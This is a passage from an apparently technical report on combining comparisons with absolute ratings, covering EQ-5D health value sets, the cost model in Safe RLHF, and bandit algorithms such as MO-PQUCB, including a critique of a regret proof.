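$$y_{rs} = 1 - d_s + b_r + e_{rs}, \qquad P(A \succ B) = F\big(\theta\,(d_B - d_A)\big)$$

The first equation describes person $r$'s time trade-off answers and the second describes choices. The same losses appear in both, and $\theta$ converts between their units, as $K$ did above. The researchers fitted the two equations together by maximum likelihood. Each loss is a sum of five weights, each multiplied by 0 for no problems, 0.152 for slight, 0.317 for moderate, 0.775 for severe and 1 for extreme. The standard errors in the table are for the weights.

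| Dimension | Weight | Standard error, both kinds of answer | Standard error, time trade-off alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.205 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Self-care | 0.206 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Usual activities | 0.179 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.391 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.472 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

Consider someone with no mobility problems, extreme problems with self-care, severe problems with usual activities, moderate pain and slight anxiety. The value of this state is

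$$1 - (0.206 + 0.179 \times 0.775 + 0.391 \times 0.317 + 0.472 \times 0.152) = 0.460$$

The worst state has a value of −0.453, and 333 of the 3,125 states are worse than dead.

Adding the choices reduced the standard errors by 30% to 45%, but it barely improved predictions of the average time trade-off values. The typical prediction error fell only from 0.078 to 0.076. The choices therefore mainly made the relative weights more precise. This gain in precision is real only if people's choices and trade-offs reflect the same losses, as the model assumes.

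Some versions of the model add a constant loss to every state short of full health. This constant cancels in a choice between two such states, so only the time trade-off answers can identify it. Garratt and colleagues preferred a model without it. Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues (2026) included it in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*, which analysed answers from 1,197 people who each completed 10 time trade-offs and 12 choices. Without the constant, their hybrid model gave slight mobility problems a loss of −0.003, which would make them slightly better than full health, although the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. In their preferred model, the worst state has a value of −0.733.

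The term $b_r$ in the Norwegian model is a personal bias that makes some respondents more willing than others to give up years of life. The model assumes that these biases average to zero. If Norwegians in general are reluctant to trade away years for reasons unrelated to health, such as religious belief, all the values will be too high, and interviewing more Norwegians wouldn't reveal the error.

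The choice of value set can matter most for the sickest patients. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) presents a hybrid value set for England, based on 996 respondents, with a minimum of −0.285. A newer UK set, based only on time trade-off answers from 1,200 adults, has a minimum of −0.567. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, adopted the UK set for its standard analyses from 27 August 2026.

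*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applies both sets to the same 7,169 survey respondents. The overall means were nearly equal, at 0.891 for the UK set and 0.885 for the English one. But for people who called their health very bad, the means were 0.243 and 0.313. Ten more years in that condition would therefore be worth 2.4 QALYs under the UK set and 3.1 under the English one.

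We can't attribute this difference to the choices alone, because the sets also differ in their samples, dates and statistical models. An official review questioned how interviewers conducted some of the English time trade-offs, although its findings remain contested. Cheng and colleagues also describe older criticism of the 1997 UK values. Those values came from different procedures for states better and worse than dead, which raised doubts about whether positive and negative values were comparable.

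### Harmful or safe

Language model developers have used a similar combination of comparisons and labels. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. One model learned from comparisons to score helpfulness. Another, the cost model, learned to score harmfulness from both comparisons and labels marking each response as harmful or safe. Raters could label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

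The cost model's loss for a pair of responses is

$$-\ln F(C_w - C_l) \;-\; \ln F(s_w C_w) \;-\; \ln F(s_l C_l)$$

Here $C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful response and $C_l$ the cost of the other. Each $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. Prompt offsets cancel in the first term but not in the other two. Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1 and a safe response to the same prompt has a cost of −1. Adding 3 to both leaves the comparison term at 0.13 but raises the sum of the label terms from 0.63 to 2.15. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between harmful and safe, whose cost is 0, so each label is an accept-or-reject answer with a threshold of zero.

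The training method needs this zero because it limits the average cost. It maximises the helpfulness score minus $\lambda$ times the cost, raising $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. Adding 3 to every cost would not change which responses the training favoured if $\lambda$ were fixed. But because $\lambda$ is adjusted to meet the limit, the same change could push a safe chatbot's average cost above the limit, and the training would then sacrifice helpfulness unnecessarily.

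Human raters found that the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training. The rounds also included new data and deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, so the drop can't all be attributed to the anchor. Tests in which GPT-4 judged the responses provide more direct evidence. Fixed penalties balanced helpfulness and harm less well, and a cost based only on a harmful-or-safe classifier reduced harm much less than the combined model did. Both the zero from the labels and the gaps from the comparisons seem to have been useful.

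Still, the limit applies to the average cost, so a very safe response can offset a harmful one. For example, costs of −4 and 2 average −1, which satisfies a limit of zero. The zero point is also approximate, since a cost model trained on data from all three rounds agreed with the human label for about 86% of test responses.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that comparisons outweigh the labels in this design. Six responses to a prompt give 15 comparisons but only 6 labels, and the comparisons force the cost model to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost than the other. The paper reports that harmless responses containing words such as "lock picking" can therefore receive high costs.

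Comparisons can rank two harmless responses while keeping both costs below zero, for example at −3 and −1. The published loss also includes two label terms for every comparison, so it repeats each label several times. But a network that learns to assign higher costs to responses containing certain words may raise the cost of a harmless response too far, and six distinct labels may not be enough to correct it. The paper's alternative trains the cost model on labelled examples without comparisons.

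A later method may lack the anchor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes fitting its cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss on harmfulness preferences, and treats a cost above zero as harmful. If that loss contains only comparisons between responses, it doesn't tie zero to harm, and a statistical guarantee that the average cost is below zero would only place that average below an arbitrary threshold.

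## How does an algorithm combine queries with utility feedback?

Dan's requests show that he puts 0.2 more weight on cleanliness than on price. They don't show whether his weights are 0.1 and 0.3, like Carla's, or 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose he spends a night at the Inn, which scores 0.7 on both objectives, and reports a utility of 0.7. Without noise,

$$0.7\,c_1 + 0.7\,c_2 = 0.7$$

so his weights sum to 1 and their mean is 0.5. His requests give a centred preference vector of (−0.1, 0.1), and adding 0.5 to both entries gives (0.4, 0.6). Carla would report 0.28 for the same stay, which gives (0.1, 0.3).

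Utility feedback alone would take longer. After Dan's night at the Inn, the site would know that his weights sum to 1, but the Palace, which scores 0 on price and 1 on cleanliness, could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to him. The site would have to send him there to find out. With 20 objectives and no noise, the site would need 20 stays at hotels with sufficiently different scores if it used utilities alone, but only one stay if requests had already revealed the centred vector.

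Cao and colleagues extend this calculation to noisy answers in an algorithm called MO-PQUCB, short for Multi-Objective Proactive Query UCB. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a standard way to choose arms under uncertainty.)

### Fitting both kinds of answer

In each round, the user makes a request, and the site updates its maximum likelihood estimate of the centred preference vector, $\hat q$. It then looks for the weights $c$ that make this expression as small as possible:

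$$\alpha \sum_{\ell} \big(\langle c, r_\ell\rangle - g_\ell\big)^2 \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,(c - \hat q)^\top U_\lambda\,(c - \hat q)$$

The sum runs over the user's past stays. For each stay, $r_\ell$ lists the hotel's observed scores and $g_\ell$ is the reported utility, so the first part measures how badly the weights predict the utilities. The second part measures how far the weights are from the query estimate. The balance between the two parts is set by $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1.

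The matrix $U_\lambda$ determines which kinds of disagreement with the query estimate count:

$$U_\lambda = U + \lambda I, \qquad U = I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

$U$ is a projector that subtracts the mean from a list of numbers. If $c$ differs from $\hat q$ by the same amount on every objective, multiplying the difference by $U$ gives zero. The projector therefore penalises wrong gaps between the weights but not their mean, which the requests can't reveal.

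The other part, $\lambda I$, adds a small penalty in every direction. Without it, the problem would have infinitely many solutions before the first stay. But $\hat q$ has a mean of zero, so $\lambda$ also pulls the user's mean weight towards zero. Here are the estimates for Dan with $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, if he reports 0.7 after every stay at the Inn. The last column replaces $U_\lambda$ with the identity matrix, as in an ordinary penalty:

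| Stays at the Inn | MO-PQUCB's estimate | Estimate with an ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10, 0.10 | −0.10, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.16, 0.36 | −0.05, 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.36, 0.56 | 0.16, 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.36, 0.56 |

The gap is correct from the start in both columns, but the ordinary penalty needs ten times as many stays to reach the same mean. Even with the projector, the penalty pulls the mean strongly towards zero after one stay. The Inn is better for Dan if his mean weight is above 0.25, and the estimate after one stay is 0.26.

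The expression is quadratic in $c$, so it has an exact solution:

$$\hat c = V^{-1}\Big(\alpha \sum_\ell g_\ell\, r_\ell + (1-\alpha)\,U_\lambda\, \hat q\Big), \qquad V = \alpha \sum_\ell r_\ell r_\ell^\top + (1-\alpha)\,U_\lambda$$

Cao and colleagues call $\hat q$ the anchor. In this report, "level anchor" refers to the utility feedback, because that feedback determines the mean weight.

In this formula, the query term has the same weight however many requests the user has made. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its weight is 0.9, while a thousand stays have a combined weight of 100. The requests therefore matter most early on, and later they matter only in directions where the hotels' scores have varied little. A maximum likelihood fit to both kinds of answer would give the requests more weight as they accumulated.

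### Choosing a hotel

The site also has to learn the hotels' scores. It averages the scores observed across all users, because a hotel's cleanliness doesn't depend on who is staying there. Write $\hat r_i$ for the average scores of hotel $i$ and $N_i$ for its number of stays. The margin of error on each score is

$$\gamma_i = \sqrt{\frac{\log(t/\rho)}{N_i}}$$

where $t$ is the round and $\rho$ controls the probability that a margin fails. The site then books the available hotel with the highest value of

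$$\langle \hat c, \hat r_i\rangle \;+\; \gamma_i \sum_d |\hat c(d)| \;+\; \beta_t\sqrt{(\hat r_i + \gamma_i \mathbf{1})^\top V^{-1} (\hat r_i + \gamma_i \mathbf{1})}$$

The first term is the estimated utility. The second is a bonus for uncertainty about the hotel, which shrinks as more people stay there. The third is a bonus for uncertainty about the user, where $\beta_t$ is a bound on the error in the estimated weights. With high probability, the total is at least the hotel's true utility. A hotel can therefore come first because it is good for the user or because the site has too little data to rule that out.

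The third term directs exploration towards the missing mean. Suppose the site has both hotels' scores and Dan has not stayed anywhere. With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, the square root is 3.3 for the Inn and 2.5 for the Palace. The Inn gets the larger bonus because its scores have a larger total, so a stay there reveals more about Dan's mean weight. After ten stays at the Inn, the square root is 0.96 for the Inn and 0.99 for the Palace, so the Palace gets the larger bonus.

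### The claimed rate

Cao and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and claim that total regret for $N$ users is at most of order

$$N\sqrt{T \log T}$$

They compare this with PRUCB, an algorithm from an earlier paper by Cao and colleagues that uses the same two kinds of bonus but learns the weights from utility feedback alone. PRUCB's regret is at most of order $N\sqrt{T}\log T$, so the claimed improvement is a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, ignoring constants. That factor is about 3.1 for 20,000 rounds and 3.7 for a million.

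PRUCB doesn't use requests, yet its average loss per round still shrinks to zero. A query-only learner can lose the same amount every night forever, as Carla and Dan showed. So in this model, utility feedback is necessary, and requests can only speed up learning.

### A missing factor in the proof

The claimed gain depends on how much the noise in the reported utilities affects the estimated weights. Cao and colleagues measure the error $\hat c - \bar c$ in a norm weighted by $V$. Leaving out constants and the number of objectives, their bound on the part caused by this noise is

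$$\alpha\sqrt{\log t}$$

The appendix derives it from a standard self-normalised bound on the noise in least squares. That bound applies when each stay adds its scores to $V$ with full weight, but here each stay has weight $\alpha$. To correct for this, the proof multiplies the scores by $\sqrt\alpha$, which puts a factor of $1/\sqrt\alpha$ in front of the bound. This factor appears in one equation but is missing from the next line. Since the result is later multiplied by $\alpha$, the noise part should apparently be $\sqrt\alpha\,\sqrt{\log t}$.

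A simpler problem supports the correction. Suppose the site estimates a single number from $n$ reports with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. When $n$ is large, the typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$ for any $\alpha$, because multiplying all the squared errors by the same number doesn't change which estimate minimizes their sum. Here $V$ is about $\alpha n$, so the error in the weighted norm is $\sqrt{\alpha n} \times \sigma/\sqrt n = \sqrt\alpha\,\sigma$. This error is proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$, so a bound proportional to $\alpha$ can't hold when $\alpha$ is very small.

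The missing factor changes the final rate:

| | As published | With the factor restored |
|---|---|---|
| Noise part of the error | $\alpha\sqrt{\log T}$ | $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Multiplier when summed over rounds | $\sqrt{T\log T/\alpha}$ | $\sqrt{T\log T/\alpha}$ |
| Regret from this part | $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\sqrt{T}\log T$ | $\sqrt{T}\log T$ |
| Regret with $\alpha = 1/\log T$ | $\sqrt{T \log T}$ | $\sqrt{T}\log T$ |

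In the last column, $\alpha$ cancels, so reducing it no longer helps and the bound has the same rate as PRUCB's. The published proof doesn't appear to establish the faster rate of $N\sqrt{T\log T}$, though another proof might, so that rate is best treated as a claim. Even if it were proved, the comparison would be between two upper bounds, and PRUCB's actual regret could be well below its bound.

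The factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ is also a poor measure of what requests could contribute. Suppose the site knows both hotels' scores and Carla's centred vector, and her reported utilities have noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Every stay then gives an estimate of her mean weight, whichever hotel she visits, so the site never has to book a hotel just to learn about her. If it averages these estimates and always books the hotel that looks better, it sends her to the wrong one on fewer than about 20 nights in total, however often she travels. This calculation assumes that the requests have already revealed her centred vector exactly, but it suggests that most of their value lies in reducing many unknown weights to one unknown mean.

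### What the experiments compared

Cao and colleagues tested MO-PQUCB on three data sets, with ten runs for each. In every round, a randomly chosen user made a request and received one recommendation.

| | Synthetic | TripAdvisor | BeerAdvocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Arms | 40 | 62 hotels | 167 beers |
| Objectives | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Rounds | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Average rounds per user | 100 | 2,000 | 1,429 |

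MO-PQUCB had the lowest regret on all three. PRUCB had higher regret than MO-PQUCB but lower regret than MO-OFUL and ConUCB, which adapt older algorithms for learning weights. The four algorithms that ignore individual preferences did not settle on the best arm for each user.

The researchers simulated users with the same model that the algorithm assumes. For TripAdvisor, they treated the overall rating in each review as the utility and the ratings for cleanliness, location, rooms, service, sleep quality and value as the hotel's scores. They estimated each user's weights by regression, then discarded the real reviews and generated new scores and utilities with Gaussian noise. They generated the requests from the Plackett–Luce model with the same weights. The experiments therefore test how well the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not whether people who ask for a clean hotel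 enjoy clean hotels more.

The regression may have had little TripAdvisor data to fit. Only 786 of the 878,561 reviews remained after filtering, spread over 257 users. That is about three reviews per user, although the paper reports removing users with fewer than ten. In the beer data, by contrast, each of the 14 users had written at least 2,000 reviews.

MO-PQUCB also received far more information than its competitors. By default, a synthetic user ranked all 20 objectives before each recommendation. PRUCB received none of these rankings. ConUCB used its own like-or-dislike questions, but its setting of $5\log T$ would allow only about 50 of them in 20,000 rounds, compared with 20,000 complete rankings for MO-PQUCB. MO-PQUCB's lead is good evidence that the rankings are useful, but weaker evidence for this way of using them, because no other algorithm in the comparison had the same data.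 The earlier paper by Cao and colleagues included a version of its algorithm that was given the true preferences. A similar benchmark here would have shown how much more regret better preference learning could remove.

Shorter rankings were less useful, as the theory predicts. On the synthetic data, regret and estimation error both fell as the number of objectives named in a request rose from 1 to 5, 10 and 20 (a request for a "cheap and clean hotel" names two). Requests that named 5 or 10 objectives did much better than those that named only 1.

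### Requests that are wrong

Real requests must also be turned from sentences into rankings by a program, which can make mistakes. Cao and colleagues model this by assuming that a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests comes from a version of the user's weights with the values assigned to the wrong objectives.

Carla names cleanliness before price 55% of the time. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of her requests has the two weights swapped, the site sees cleanliness first with probability

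$$\tfrac12 + (1 - 2\epsilon)(0.55 - 0.5)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, this is 53%, and finding out which objective she cares about more takes about 2.8 times as many requests. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, it is 50%, and she looks indifferent. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for complete rankings, showing that the error in the centred vector is at least of order $1/\big((1-2\epsilon)\sqrt{DL}\big)$ after $L$ rankings of $D$ objectives, and that it stops shrinking once $\epsilon$ reaches about one half.

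Keeping the corruption rate below one half doesn't guarantee success. The model allows any scrambling, including one that leaves the weights in place. If a site receives requests with cleanliness first 53% of the time, the user may have a gap of 0.2 with a fifth of her requests swapped, or a gap of 0.12 with none swapped, and more requests won't show which. Cao and colleagues describe their robust estimator as consistent below the threshold, but its error bound contains a term proportional to $\epsilon$ that remains however many requests arrive. For two objectives, one half is the limit for learning which matters more, but the size of the gap is uncertain at any fixed corruption rate.

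The robust estimator gives each request $j$ its own correction $\delta_j$ to the weights and charges for every correction:

$$\sum_j \ell(S_j;\, c + \delta_j) \;+\; \eta \sum_j \|\delta_j\|_2$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood of ranking $S_j$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. Ordinary requests are meant to get a correction of exactly zero, while a badly scrambled request gets a large one so that it stops distorting $c$.

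However, the guarantee requires the penalty $\eta$ to be at least $D^3/3$, which seems too large for the corrections to have any effect. Each choice in a ranking contributes at most $\sqrt2$ to the slope of the log-likelihood, and the last choice is forced, so a correction of length 1 can improve the fit by at most $\sqrt2\,(D-1)$. For the six TripAdvisor objectives, that is about 7, while the penalty is at least 72, so every correction is zero and the method is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. The experiments may have used a smaller penalty, but then the guarantee wouldn't apply.

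With a fifth of requests corrupted, the robust version still had lower regret than all the baselines. Regret rose as corruption increased, but not excessively. Utility feedback probably explains much of this robustness, because an algorithm could learn the weights from it even if it ignored requests. The one-half threshold limits what the site can learn from requests, but the whole algorithm need not fail there.

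The claimed regret has the same feature:

$$N\big(\sqrt{T\log T} + \sqrt{\epsilon T}\,\log T\big)$$

For a fixed $\epsilon$, the second term grows at PRUCB's rate, so the claimed gain holds only if $\epsilon$ is at most about $1/\log T$, which for 20,000 rounds is one wrong request in ten. The proof also reuses the noise bound that is missing a factor. To get the claimed rate, the designer has to choose $\alpha$ based on $\epsilon$, which in practice means estimating how often the requests are wrong.

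A final experiment used language models to write and interpret the requests. One model turned a simulated user's ranking into a sentence, and a second copy of it turned the sentence back into a ranking. The researchers tested five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, on 2,000 rounds of hotel recommendations. All five versions had much lower regret than the equal-weight, Pareto and contextual bandit baselines. Regret rose only gradually as the researchers added scrambled rankings and vague requests such as "Please recommend a hotel for a business trip."

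In the published example, the user's full ranking was cleanliness, sleep quality, service, rooms, value, location. The sentence mentioned only the first three, so the second model had to guess the order of the rest. It put location ahead of value, reversing the user's order, and the algorithm would have treated this guess as the user's own answer. Passing on only the three objectives the user named would avoid the error, since the Plackett–Luce formula already handles partial rankings.

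### If the noise in requests is misjudged

MO-PQUCB adds and subtracts numbers from utility feedback and preference queries, so they need a common unit. Utility feedback is in the unit users report their enjoyment in. The query estimate is in units of the noise that Cao and colleagues assumed in requests, and requests alone can't show whether they assumed the right amount.

Suppose Dan is three times as consistent as the model assumes. He then names cleanliness first 65% of the time instead of 55%, and the site calculates a gap of 0.6 between his weights instead of 0.2. His night at the Inn shows that the weights sum to 1, so the site estimates them as 0.2 and 0.8. It therefore values the Palace at 0.8 for him instead of the true 0.6, and sends him to the wrong hotel.

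His report of 0.6 from the Palace contradicts the estimate, but the query term still favors the Palace. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a negligible $\lambda$ and no noise in the utilities, the Palace remains ahead until he has stayed about 35 times at each hotel. After that, the utilities outweigh the query term and the site books the Inn. The mistake is therefore temporary, unlike the missing mean in query-only learning. The low fixed weight on the requests wastes information when the noise is correctly specified, but here it limits the damage.

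A fixed misjudgement of the noise does more harm to the theory. The bound $\beta_t$ assumes that the query estimate converges to the true centred vector. If it converges to three times that vector, the confidence region can exclude the true weights, and the guarantee no longer applies. Widening the region to allow for a constant error restores a bound, but with $\alpha = 1/\log T$ this adds a term of order $\sqrt T\log T$ to the regret. That term would cancel the claimed gain even if the original proof were correct.

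The simulated hotel users show how arbitrary the assumed size can be. An overall rating is roughly an average of the aspect ratings, so a user's six regression weights probably sum to about 1. If two of them are 0.3 and 0.1, the simulated user names the more important aspect first only 55% of the time, unless the researchers rescaled the weights. If TripAdvisor collected overall ratings out of 10 instead of 5, both weights would double and the figure would rise to 60%, even though real travellers would be no more consistent.

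A possible remedy is to estimate the conversion factor along with the mean:

$$c = a\,\mathbf{1} + b\,\hat q$$

Dan's stay at the Inn shows that his weights sum to 1, and his stay at the Palace shows that the second weight is 0.6. The first weight is then 0.4 and the true gap between them is 0.2, so $b$ is one third. Garratt and colleagues used a parameter of this kind to put choices and time trade-offs on a common scale in the Norwegian health study. With 20 objectives, the site would need to learn two numbers from utility feedback instead of 20, provided the requests give the right ratios between the gaps.

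### When either source can find the best arm

The roles of queries and utility feedback change when people compare the arms themselves. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that, in each round, selects one arm and sees a numerical reward, and also selects a pair of arms and sees which one wins. The only link between the two kinds of feedback is that an arm with a higher average reward wins more than half of its comparisons with a lower one. Either kind alone can therefore identify the best arm.

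The learner's regret is a weighted sum of two parts. The rewards part counts the shortfall of the arm selected for its reward, and the comparisons part is the usual regret of a dueling bandit. Let $w$ be the weight on the first part and $1-w$ the weight on the second. For each inferior arm $k$, let $\Delta_k^R$ be its shortfall in average reward and $\Delta_k^D$ the probability that it loses to the best arm, minus one half. Wang and colleagues prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to

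$$\sum_k \min\left\{\frac{w}{\Delta_k^R},\; \frac{1-w}{\Delta_k^D}\right\}\log T$$

if the best arm is also the most efficient opponent for testing each of the others.

The minimum arises because evidence against an arm adds up across the two sources. The learner needs a total of about $\log T$ units of evidence to rule an arm out, and it minimizes regret by getting all of it from the source that adds less regret per unit. Suppose the Station's average reward is 0.1 below the Garden's, the Garden wins 73% of their comparisons, and $w = 0.5$. The regret is proportional to $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for rewards and $0.5/0.23 \approx 2.2$ for comparisons, so the learner should use comparisons to rule out the Station, though it might use rewards for another hotel.

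Since the model gives no formula for converting a win rate into a reward, the learner can't combine both in one least-squares fit the way MO-PQUCB does. Instead, ElimFusion, the simpler of Wang and colleagues' algorithms, keeps one list of candidate arms and removes an arm as soon as either type of feedback shows it is inferior. In one of their simulations, this reduced regret by 81.3% compared with keeping a separate list for each type.

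The other algorithm, DecoFusion, estimates which source adds less regret for each arm. In each round, it randomly picks one source to test an uncertain arm and uses the other on the arm that currently looks best. Its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, under the same assumption about opponents. In that simulation, its regret was about 41 times lower than ElimFusion's.

If one source of feedback adds no regret, DecoFusion's total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. For example, when comparisons add no regret, it tests arms only by comparing them and selects the arm that appears best when it has to earn a reward. Even if requests like "cheap and clean" added no regret, they would not allow this in Cao and colleagues' model, because the site would still need utility feedback.
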